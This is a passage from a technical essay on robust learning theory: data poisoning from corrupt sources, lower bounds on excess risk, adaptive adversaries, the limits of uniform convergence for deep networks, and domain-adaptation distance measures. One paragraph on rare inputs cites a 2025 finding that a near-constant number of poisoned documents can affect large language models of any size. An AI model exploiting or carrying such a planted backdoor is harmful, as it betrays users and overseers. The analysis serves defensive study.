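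The doubling trick from Theorem 3 then applies again. One can pair random archives from the first world with random archives from the second so that the two archives differ in only a fraction of about 2γ√m of the pairs. Whenever they differ, the adversary supplies the missing partner. With γ = α/(4√m), this takes at most αN/2 archives on average, and he can supply αN. The learner therefore faces the same collection in both worlds, and in one of them its excess risk is at least α/(2√m) with probability at least 1/4, for any number of sources. For α = 0.1, the lower bounds compare as follows.

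| Messages per source | Perfect labels, α/(2m) | Noisy labels, α/(2√m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

The same rate appears in related problems. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) quotes Qiao and Valiant's result that no number of batches can guarantee an L1 error below α/√(2m) when estimating a distribution over two or more values. Konstantinov and colleagues cite lower bounds of order α/√m for distributed optimisation.

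So α/√m is the right order for noisy labels, but the 2020 bound has an extra factor, because its corruption term for a class of VC dimension d is of order α√(d/m). *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* replaces this with

α·√( ln(1/α)/m ),

up to a constant, for α up to 0.4. For the review classifiers with d = 1,601, removing √d lowers the term by a factor of about 40, before constants and the logarithm.

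The improvement comes from scoring sources on one set of examples at a time, such as the messages that a given model gets wrong. The 2020 filter compares two archives on every model at once, so its threshold has to allow for the model on which two clean archives happen to differ most. For each set, Jain and Orlitsky's method computes the share of each source's examples that fall in the set and takes the median of these shares. A source scores zero if its share is within 3·√( ln(6e/α)/m ) of the median, and otherwise its score is the squared difference. Most clean sources score zero on any given set. The method removes sources until no set has a high total score, and it may remove up to a fraction α/6 of the clean ones.

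The theorem requires many sources, of order (d·ln(m/α) + ln(1/δ))/α². With d = 10, m = 10,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 11,800 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the theorem gives no guarantee to a company with ten contractors. It also gives no efficient algorithm for general classes. For classifiers that are unions of intervals on a line, Jain and Orlitsky give a polynomial-time algorithm, but it needs more sources by a factor of √m/α, which is 1,000 in this example.

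If the labels are perfect, a lower error is possible. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, found a class for which the error is at least of order αd/m. He also gave a learner that needs of order αN + ln N times as much data as a single clean task, provided N is at most of order d. Spread over N sources, this gives an error of about (d/m)·(α + ln N/N), ignoring logarithms in the error itself. The two results agree once α is larger than ln N/N. However, Qiao conjectures that any learner for which the factor of extra data grows more slowly than N must take more than polynomial time. If he is right, much of the benefit of sharing data could be computationally out of reach in practice.

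### When most sources are corrupt

All of these positive results require a majority of the sources to be clean, and this requirement is unavoidable without further information. If five of ten archives are corrupt, the adversary can fill them with realistic data in which newsletters are labeled as spam, while newsletters in the five clean archives are labeled as legitimate. Each group is internally consistent, and nothing in the data identifies the clean one.

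A few trusted labels can break the tie. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) studies workers who are paid to label items. Its motivating example is a survey in which more than 60 per cent of respondents said, with high confidence, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Let g be the share of honest workers, and suppose each of them mislabels any item with probability at most η. The others may collude. The learner can ask many workers about the same item, and can also buy a label from an expert who is always right.

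At least a share (1 − η)g of the workers are honest and answer correctly, so at most 1 − (1 − η)g can agree on a wrong label. With g = 0.2 and η = 0.01, that limit is 80.2 per cent. The learner can accept any label that a larger share agrees on. Otherwise, it asks the expert and drops the workers who were wrong, so colluding workers must answer correctly to avoid being dropped.

Zeng and Shen assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors. They prove that when η is below g/16, a polynomial-time learner succeeds with a number of expert labels that depends on g but not on the accuracy required. The number of crowd labels it uses is a constant multiple of what a learner with perfect labels would need.

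The company could use this method if it sent its own messages to the contractors for labelling. It can't use the method on finished archives, because contractors who supply their own messages never label the same message. For those archives, it needs a reference sample like the one in the 2019 method.

### When honest sources differ

The 2020 theorem also assumes that every honest source has the same distribution. Qiao allows honest sources to have different input distributions, as long as one rule labels them all correctly. A learner can then find a good classifier for each honest source separately, but it can't guarantee finding a single classifier that works for all of them.

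Suppose only one honest contractor supplies mail in Finnish, and a corrupt contractor sends the same kind of mail with the labels reversed. A single filter must fail on the mail of one of the two, and the learner can't tell which is honest. If each contractor gets his own filter, the honest one still gets a good filter, and the corrupt one's filter harms no one else. Counting neighbours doesn't help here, because no other honest archive covers the same mail.

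Differences between sources can be expensive even when everyone is honest. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider N honest sources with different distributions and one classifier that is best for all of them. The learner may choose how much data to take from each source and may return a different classifier for each. If the labels are perfect, it needs about (d + N)/ε examples in total to come within ε of the best error on every source, so each additional source adds little. But if a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the total is at least of order

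d/ε + N·min( 1/ε², d/ε ).

With ten sources, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, learning from perfect labels would require about 11,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With noise, the formula gives 110,000, which is no better than the 100,000 needed to learn each source on its own. Sharing still helps with richer classes. For d = 1,601, learning separately takes about 1.6 million examples and sharing takes about 260,000.

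The extra examples are needed to check the result. Telling whether a classifier errs on 25 or 26 per cent of one hospital's patients takes on the order of 10,000 labelled patients from that hospital, and data from the other hospitals can't replace them. Learning from a single source with the same noise doesn't require this check, because ERM gets within ε of the best error using about d/ε examples.

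### When the adversary influences future clean data

The 2020 proof assumes that the adversary acts only after the clean sample is complete. The proof would not cover a spammer who learns which of his messages entered the company's archive and changes what he sends next, because the later "clean" mail would depend on the sample.

*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) analyses this situation as a game. In each round, an adversary presents an item and sees whether a sampler keeps or discards it. At the end, every set in a given family should contain nearly the same fraction of the sample as of the whole stream. A finite VC dimension is enough to ensure this when the items are independent draws, but not when an adaptive adversary chooses them.

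Thresholds fail even though they have VC dimension 1. Suppose the company archives one message in a hundred at random, and the spammer controls the share of exclamation marks in each message. He starts with a share of 0.5. After each message that enters the archive, he sends only higher values, and after each one that doesn't, only lower values, always choosing the middle of the remaining range. Every archived message then has a lower value than every discarded one. A threshold between the two groups therefore has the whole archive below it but only about 1 per cent of the stream.

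The relevant dimension here is the Littlestone dimension, the largest L for which an adversary can pick L examples one after another, each depending on the labels so far, such that each of the 2^L possible label sequences fits some model in the class. The VC dimension has the same definition except that the adversary must name all the examples in advance. For thresholds on the real numbers, the adversary can keep halving the remaining range indefinitely, and some threshold always fits the labels, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

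Alon and colleagues prove that a family has uniform convergence in this game exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite. A simple random sample of order (L + ln(1/δ))/ε² is then enough. The survey *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) points out that this is the classical bound with L in place of the VC dimension. This replacement has a smaller effect for data in a computer, because a class of n models has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ n. Thresholds on 64-bit numbers, for example, have a dimension of at most 64.

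When the task is to estimate a whole distribution, an adversary can gain from reading the sample even if it acts only after the sample is complete. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a class of distributions that a learner can estimate from clean samples. The learner can also estimate them, with error proportional to the corruption, when an adversary adds points without seeing the sample. If the adversary reads the sample first, no learner can keep the error within any constant multiple of the share of points added. The adversary makes samples from two distributions look alike by adding to one the kind of points that would reveal the other, rather than deleting those points from the other.

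Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and it relies on distributions with unboundedly many possible values. For finite domains, they cite a general method by Blanc and co-authors that makes a learner robust to such adversaries by drawing a larger dataset and training on a random part of it. The size of the larger dataset grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values. Binary classifiers of finite VC dimension avoid the problem because ERM keeps its 2α guarantee even against an adversary who has seen all the data.

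### Rare inputs

Even a guarantee that passes all these tests limits only the average loss. Suppose it ensures that training on the wrong data raises the average loss by at most D. If the loss rises by Δ on inputs of total probability p and stays the same elsewhere, the average rises by pΔ. The guarantee therefore allows Δ to be as large as D/p, or larger if the model improves on the other inputs.

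For ten archives with one corrupt, the bound on excess risk was 0.031. The error rate on mail from a bank that sends 10 per cent of messages could therefore rise by 0.31. For a bank that sends 3 per cent or less, D/p is above 1, so the filter could misclassify all of the bank's mail without violating the guarantee. In the extreme case, Theorem 3, the floor of only 0.000005 comes from a filter that is always wrong about one particular message.

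Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that under malicious noise an adversary can force any learner, however much data it has, to treat two groups differently. The difference the adversary can force is inversely proportional to the smaller group's share. In some cases, the learner returns a classifier that is very unfair but has the best possible accuracy, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

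The company could compute the discrepancy on one bank's messages alone. But if those are 1 per cent of the mail, each archive has only 100 of them, and the sampling error s rises from 0.026 to 0.26. The filter's threshold would rise to 0.52, so most attacks would pass. To protect in this way a group that makes up a fraction p of the mail, the company would need 1/p times as much data.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a near-constant number of poisoned documents affected large language models of different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more text and the poisoned share was therefore smaller. This is compatible with the discrepancy bound. For r altered documents out of m, the bound is r/m, which tends to zero as m grows and r stays fixed, but it places almost no restriction on what a model does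 with the few inputs an attacker cares about.

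## 2019 to 2026: why the bounds are loose for large models, and tighter measures

Even a small discrepancy leaves rare inputs unprotected, and with a large neural network the company can't expect a small one. If some model in H gets every label in S₁ right and every label in S₂ wrong, D is 1 and the bound 2D is useless. Some linear classifier does this to the company's two archives if there are at least 20,000 features and the messages' feature vectors are linearly independent. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, start from the known puzzle that a large network can fit randomly labelled data perfectly, yet does well on new data once it has fitted the real labels. Such a network can also fit S₁ together with a copy of S₂ in which every label is flipped, so D is 1.

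D is 1 even when both archives are clean samples of the same mail, provided they have no messages in common. For two clean samples of equal size, D is at most 2s with high probability, so s must be at least ½. The guarantee of 2s for training on a clean archive is then at least 1, which is as uninformative as the guarantee for swapping archives. The 2020 filter's threshold is also at least 1, so it would keep every source, however corrupt. In practice, networks trained on the two clean archives would have about the same error rate on future mail.

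### A model that no training run returns

*Positional Attention* analyzes a case where the class contains a perfect model. A network has to find the smallest number in a list of whole numbers, and the loss is the absolute error. The numbers run from 0 to 3 in training and from 0 to 4 in use. The network finds the minimum by comparing two numbers at a time. A layer that can compute the smaller of two numbers can also compute the larger if two signs are changed, so the class also contains the maximum function.

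Long lists nearly always contain both the lowest and the highest possible number. On such lists the maximum function is off by 3 in training and by 4 in use, so the discrepancy is at least 1. With 1,000 lists in each dataset, the discrepancy is at least 1 with probability at least 0.8 once the lists have about 45 numbers. Collecting more lists wouldn't bring it noticeably below 1. The bound therefore allows an average error of 1 on numbers no larger than 4, even though the minimum function makes no errors in either setting and a trained network may come close to it.

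The maximum function has almost the highest possible loss on the training lists, so no sensible training run would return it. This worst case also stops the bound from explaining differences between architectures. In the paper's experiments, networks whose attention depends only on position performed much better on a wider range of numbers than standard Transformers did. Both kinds of network can represent the minimum and the maximum, at least approximately, so the bound has the same worst case for both.

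### Keeping only the models that training returns

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which the bound stays loose even when H contains only the models that training actually produces.

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first part of an input is a signal, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part is p independent normal noise coordinates, each with variance 32/p. Training takes one gradient step from zero on m examples. The weights on the signal become 2mu, and the weights on the noise become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of an input's coordinates.

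Let S be the training set and S′ a copy of it with the noise reversed in every example. For p = 1,000m, the total multiplied by the correct label is roughly as follows, where a positive number means a correct prediction.

| Data | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs | 4 | typically within 1 of 0 | about 4 |
| Training set S | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Reversed copy S′ | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

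The noise contributes 32 on a training example because that example's noise vector is part of the weights. The classifier labels nearly all fresh inputs correctly but misclassifies every example in S′. The normal distribution of the noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a training set as S.

Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest possible uniform convergence bound. The definition allows discarding any collection of datasets with total probability δ, and it includes only the models that training produces from the remaining datasets. The bound is the largest difference between risk and empirical risk over these models and datasets. Theorem 3.1 states that for δ up to ¼ and enough noise coordinates (of order m·ln(m/δ) and m·ln(1/ε)), the trained classifier's risk exceeds its training error by at most ε, but this bound is at least 1 − ε. Discarding datasets doesn't help because it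 removes S or its reversed copy at most half the time, so some pairs remain intact. The model trained on one dataset in such a pair misclassifies every example in the other.

The discrepancy has the same problem. Let T be a second clean sample, independent of S. The model trained on S′ gets everything in S wrong and nearly everything in T right, so D between S and T is close to 1. Yet the models trained on S, S′ and T all have almost no risk, so swapping one dataset for another barely changes the risk.

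A network trained in the usual way behaved similarly. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. As the number of training points m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, which again has the same distribution as the training set.

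They also evaluated published bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the error to about 30 per cent of its original value and raise the bounds more than sixfold. These results are for networks trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

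The theorem covers constructed examples, and it is a conjecture that its lesson extends to deep networks in general. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that training produces a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities around the training points. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on the weights. Their result also concerns two-sided bounds, which count a good model that looks bad on S′ as a failure, even though overfitting is the opposite error, in which a bad model looks good.

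That last limit matters for the two-dataset inequality, whose proof needs only that h₁ isn't much worse on S₂ than on S₁ and that h₂ isn't much worse on S₁ than on S₂. Both conditions hold easily for S and T in the example. But checking them requires both trained models and both datasets, and anyone who has those can compare the models directly.

### The reply in defence of uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the tool to a different model. They pair the trained model h with a surrogate g, which may fit the training data less well but belongs to a class with uniform convergence. The risk of h splits into three parts:

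R(h) = R̂(g) + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R(h) − R(g)].

Uniform convergence bounds the first bracket, and a separate argument has to bound the second. They did this for trained classifiers that fit their data perfectly, have small risk, and belong to no fixed class with a tight two-sided bound. They built their surrogates by averaging over part of the randomness and by removing noise.

In the example above, a natural surrogate sets the weights on the noise to zero. It has few parameters, and on fresh inputs it almost always agrees with the full classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this surrogate and objected that a bound for it wouldn't fully explain why the original classifier does well. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. The company would need only a valid bound, whichever model was used to derive it. In practice, it is hard to find a surrogate for a real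 network and prove that the second bracket is small.

The 2021 thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* also concluded that the weakness lies in uniform convergence itself. It considered a simpler explanation, that networks have unusual margins only around their training points, but found no strong evidence for it.

### Localized discrepancy

Other researchers kept the worst case but took it over fewer models. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, keep only models whose source risk is at most r. Call this set H_r. Their distance is

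disc_r(S → T) = sup over h, h′ in H_r of ( P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′) ).

Apart from a factor of 2, this is the HΔH-divergence on a smaller class and without the absolute value, so it depends on which domain is the source. If r exceeds the joint error λ, every h in H_r satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc_r(S → T) + λ.

The older proof still works. It compares h with h*, the model that attains λ, and h* is in H_r because its source risk is at most λ.

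This tightens the bound in Hanneke and Kpotufe's example from Feng and Tian's lecture. In that example, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label changes at ½. The old bound added ½ however good the model was. A threshold with source risk at most r lies within 2r of ½, so two such thresholds disagree on an interval of length at most 4r. An interval of length 4r has probability 2r in the source and 4r in the target, so disc_r is the difference, 2r. With r = 0.01, the bound adds 0.02 instead of 0.5.

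The direction can matter a great deal. Let one distribution be uniform between 0 and 1 and the other uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, with the same label change at ½. The unlocalized distance is 0.9 both ways. If the narrow distribution is the source, disc_r is 0 for r below ¼, because a threshold that does well so close to the boundary does well everywhere. With the wide one as the source and r = 0.01, it is 0.18. (Zhang and colleagues swap the words "source" and "target" when they first present this example, but their formulas give these values.)

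Localization has a price. The company doesn't know λ without target labels, so it can't be sure that r is large enough, and λ stays in the bound. Finite samples add a further requirement. To work from n labelled source examples, r must exceed λ by more than

4·( d·(1 + 4·ln(n/d)) + ln(16/δ) ) / n.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.117. In return, the main sampling error on the source shrinks by a factor of order √r. For the review classifiers with d = 1,601, the required margin is 5.3, so H_r would contain every model in H.

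Localization also doesn't help with networks that can memorise. A network that gets all of S₁ right and all of S₂ wrong has zero empirical source risk, so it satisfies any limit on source loss.

### Transfer exponents and moduli

Hanneke and Kpotufe had already suggested a localized form of the labelled discrepancy in their earlier work on the value of target data. They also introduced the transfer exponent there, which relates the two excess risks by a power instead of a difference. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that every h in H satisfies

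target excess risk ≤ C·(source excess risk)^(1/ρ) + b,

where b is the worst target excess risk among the models that are best on the source.

Suppose the target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the label changes at ½, and source inputs become rare near ½, with density 4·|x − ½|. A threshold that misses ½ by u has a target risk of u but a source risk of only 2u², so the exponent is 2, with C = 1/√2 and b = 0. A source risk of 0.02 guarantees a target risk of at most 0.1, and a source risk of 0.0002 guarantees at most 0.01. The labelled discrepancy is 0.125, which occurs when the threshold misses by ¼, so a bound that adds it never falls below 0.125, however much source data the company has. The bound based on the exponent keeps falling as more source data reduce the source risk, though slowly.

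*Help Me Help You* generalises this with what Hanneke and Kpotufe call the weak modulus, δ(ε), the largest target excess risk of any model whose source excess risk is at most ε. In this notation, the limit described earlier for such measures, the better of the two datasets' separate guarantees, is

min( ε_T, δ(ε_S) ),

where ε_T and ε_S are the excess risks achievable from the target data alone and the source data alone.

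Their strong modulus uses both datasets at once. It first keeps the models with target excess risk at most ε₁, then from these keeps the ones whose source risk is within ε₂ of the lowest among them, and finally takes the largest target excess risk that remains. Three filters are enough to see the difference:

| Filter | Source excess risk | Target excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.30 |
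| c | 0.20 | 0.08 |

If the source data can rule out only filters with source excess risk above 0.01, a and b remain, and the guarantee is 0.30. If the target data can rule out only those with target excess risk above 0.10, a and c remain, and the guarantee is 0.08. Only a remains when both datasets are used.

Nobody can compute these moduli in practice, because they depend on the true risks. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner can still achieve the strong modulus's rate without knowing the modulus, by keeping, for each dataset, the set of models that the data can't rule out. Two common shortcuts, pooling the data and using target data to choose between a source-trained and a target-trained model, can fail to achieve even the weaker rate. Hanneke and Kpotufe's own procedures are mostly theoretical, although for linear regression with squared loss they reduce to efficiently solvable convex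 problems. If a network can memorise, the models that do best on the source may include some that fail on every target input, so b and δ(ε) may both be close to 1.

### Assuming a shared feature instead of a small distance

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, drop the requirement that source and target be close. Their learner has a collection of feature maps, each of which reduces an input to some of its features, and classifies a target example by its nearest source examples in the reduced space. They assume that at least one map keeps all the information needed to classify the source, places every target example close to some source example, and gives nearby source and target examples the same best label.

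Suppose each message has two features, the number of links and the hour it arrived, and only the number of links is predictive for the users' mail. How much data the company needs depends on what the contractor's mail looks like.

- If the hour doesn't predict spam in the contractor's archive, his labels alone rule it out.
- If it does predict spam there, but the users' mail arrives at hours that never occur in his archive, unlabelled user mail rules it out.
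- If the hours overlap as well, and the two features suggest different labels for the users' mail, the company needs some labels from users.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the conditions for the first two situations are both necessary and sufficient. Source data are enough when every map that preserves the source task also matches the two domains correctly, and no learner can guarantee success without that condition. For the third situation, they bound the number of target labels needed by a measure of how rich the collection of maps is. The two domains may have no inputs in common, in which case a bound based on discrepancy is often useless.

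The guarantees depend on an assumption that the company can't fully check before it has target labels. They also require a clear gap between the classes. They apply only as the sample grows without limit, so they don't provide a number for 10,000 messages.

### Fixing the trained model

The HΔH-divergence takes the worst case over two models, but the company usually cares about one, the filter it has just trained. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, hold that model h fixed and compare it with a small set P of "check models". Write R_T(h, h′) for the share of target inputs on which h and h′ disagree. By the triangle inequality,

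R_T(h) ≤ sup over h′ in P of R_T(h, h′) + min over h′ in P of R_T(h′).

The company can estimate the first term from unlabelled mail. Chuang and colleagues also prove that this term differs from the true risk of h by at most the highest target risk in P. If every check model has a target error of at most 0.10 and the largest disagreement is 0.30, the true error of h lies between 0.20 and 0.40.

The result then depends on the check models, whose target errors, like λ, can't be observed. Chuang and colleagues choose networks that have a low source loss and similar internal representations of the two domains. They warn that a network can match the domains too closely. In a two-dimensional example, a flexible enough encoder matches source classes to the wrong target classes, so it satisfies the training objective perfectly but misclassifies every target input. In tests on images of digits, making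 the encoder deeper than its best depth raised the target error by 19.8 per cent for one pair of datasets and 8.8 per cent for another.

Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy (2023) also keeps h fixed. It is the largest value of R_T(h, h′) − R_S(h, h′) over a class of critics h′. If using the correct labelling in place of h′ gives a difference no larger than this maximum, the target risk of h is at most its source risk plus the maximum, with no λ term. They reported that this condition held in practically every shift they tried, and that the bounds were consistently informative for deep networks.

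Those shifts were not adversarial. In the newsletter example, the two archives have the same distribution of messages, so every critic disagrees with h equally often in both and the disagreement discrepancy is 0. But the filter's error on the users' mail is 0.3. The condition fails for the same reason that λ was large.

### Choosing training data for language models

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synergy over Discrepancy*, used a discrepancy to decide which kinds of text to combine when fine-tuning a language model. They divide the domains into groups and train on one group at a time, adding small trainable modules called adapters. For each way of dividing the domains they compute a score G. It rewards "synergy" s between domains in the same group and subtracts their discrepancy d and a cost for changing the model:

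G = Σ ( κ·s − d ) − capacity cost,

where κ sets the weight on synergy and the sum covers all pairs within a group.

Their first theorem bounds a model's average risk over the domains by its average training loss, plus terms for capacity, sampling error and discrepancy. The model trains on samples from the same domains in which it will be used, not on a substitute dataset, so the bound holds without the discrepancy term. Adding a positive quantity to a valid upper bound keeps it valid, so including the term doesn't show that similar domains help each other.

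The second theorem bounds the risk of the worst group by max(0, 1 − G), plus sampling error, so the best division is the one with the highest G. The proof doesn't establish this bound. Ye and colleagues start from a bound of 1 plus capacity and discrepancy, which is already uninformative for an error rate. They then say they will subtract and add the synergy term, but only the subtraction appears in the next line. The bound also fails in the simple case of two domains with identical text whose labels are coin flips. If κ = 1, then s = 1 and d = 0, and G is close to 1 if the model barely changes. The bound is then near 0, plus sampling error, but no model can be right more than half the time.

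The experiments have to be judged separately from the theory. The theory defines d as a supremum over a hypothesis class, but the experiments compute it as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, using the frequencies of words and word pairs. This divergence doesn't depend on the model or the task. Synergy is the average of vocabulary overlap and the similarity of sentence embeddings.

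The method beat every alternative by 0.2 to 0.9 points out of 100 with three language models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, on summarising news, answering questions, and classifying sentiment and topics. Ye and colleagues tested the grouping rule itself on two question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Rule for grouping | Question answering (F1) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) |
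|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Word-frequency divergence only | 69.3 | 40.0 |
| Embedding similarity only | 69.6 | 40.3 |
| Combined score | 70.5 | 40.9 |

Here, grouping by divergence alone beats random grouping by about a point, but other results in the same paper make that gain hard to rely on. A robustness test on the same four datasets, with the synergy weight set to zero, gives 70.3 and 40.8 for what appears to be the same rule. On the original tasks, minimising divergence alone gave a summary score of 40.8, compared with 41.7 for random grouping and 41.2 for training on everything at once. There are also only seven ways to split four datasets into two groups, and the score tables have no error bars.

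Ye and colleagues also report that pairs of tasks with lower discrepancy gained more, from 1.8 points for news and question answering down to 0.9 for news and topics. But in seven of the eight combinations they list, discrepancy and synergy sum to exactly 1, so we can't separate the two using these data. Some of the baselines are also puzzling. The average for sentiment and question answering is 89.5, although the best alternatives score about 90 on sentiment and 66 on question answering.

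The strongest evidence for G is its correlation of −0.81 with the loss on the worst domain across 20 random divisions. That supports G as a rule of thumb, though it doesn't separate the effect of the discrepancy from the effects of the other two ingredients. On a larger mixture of twelve domains, choosing the groups by G instead of at random improved accuracy from 83.7 to 84.0 per cent and the summary score from 37.5 to 38.1.
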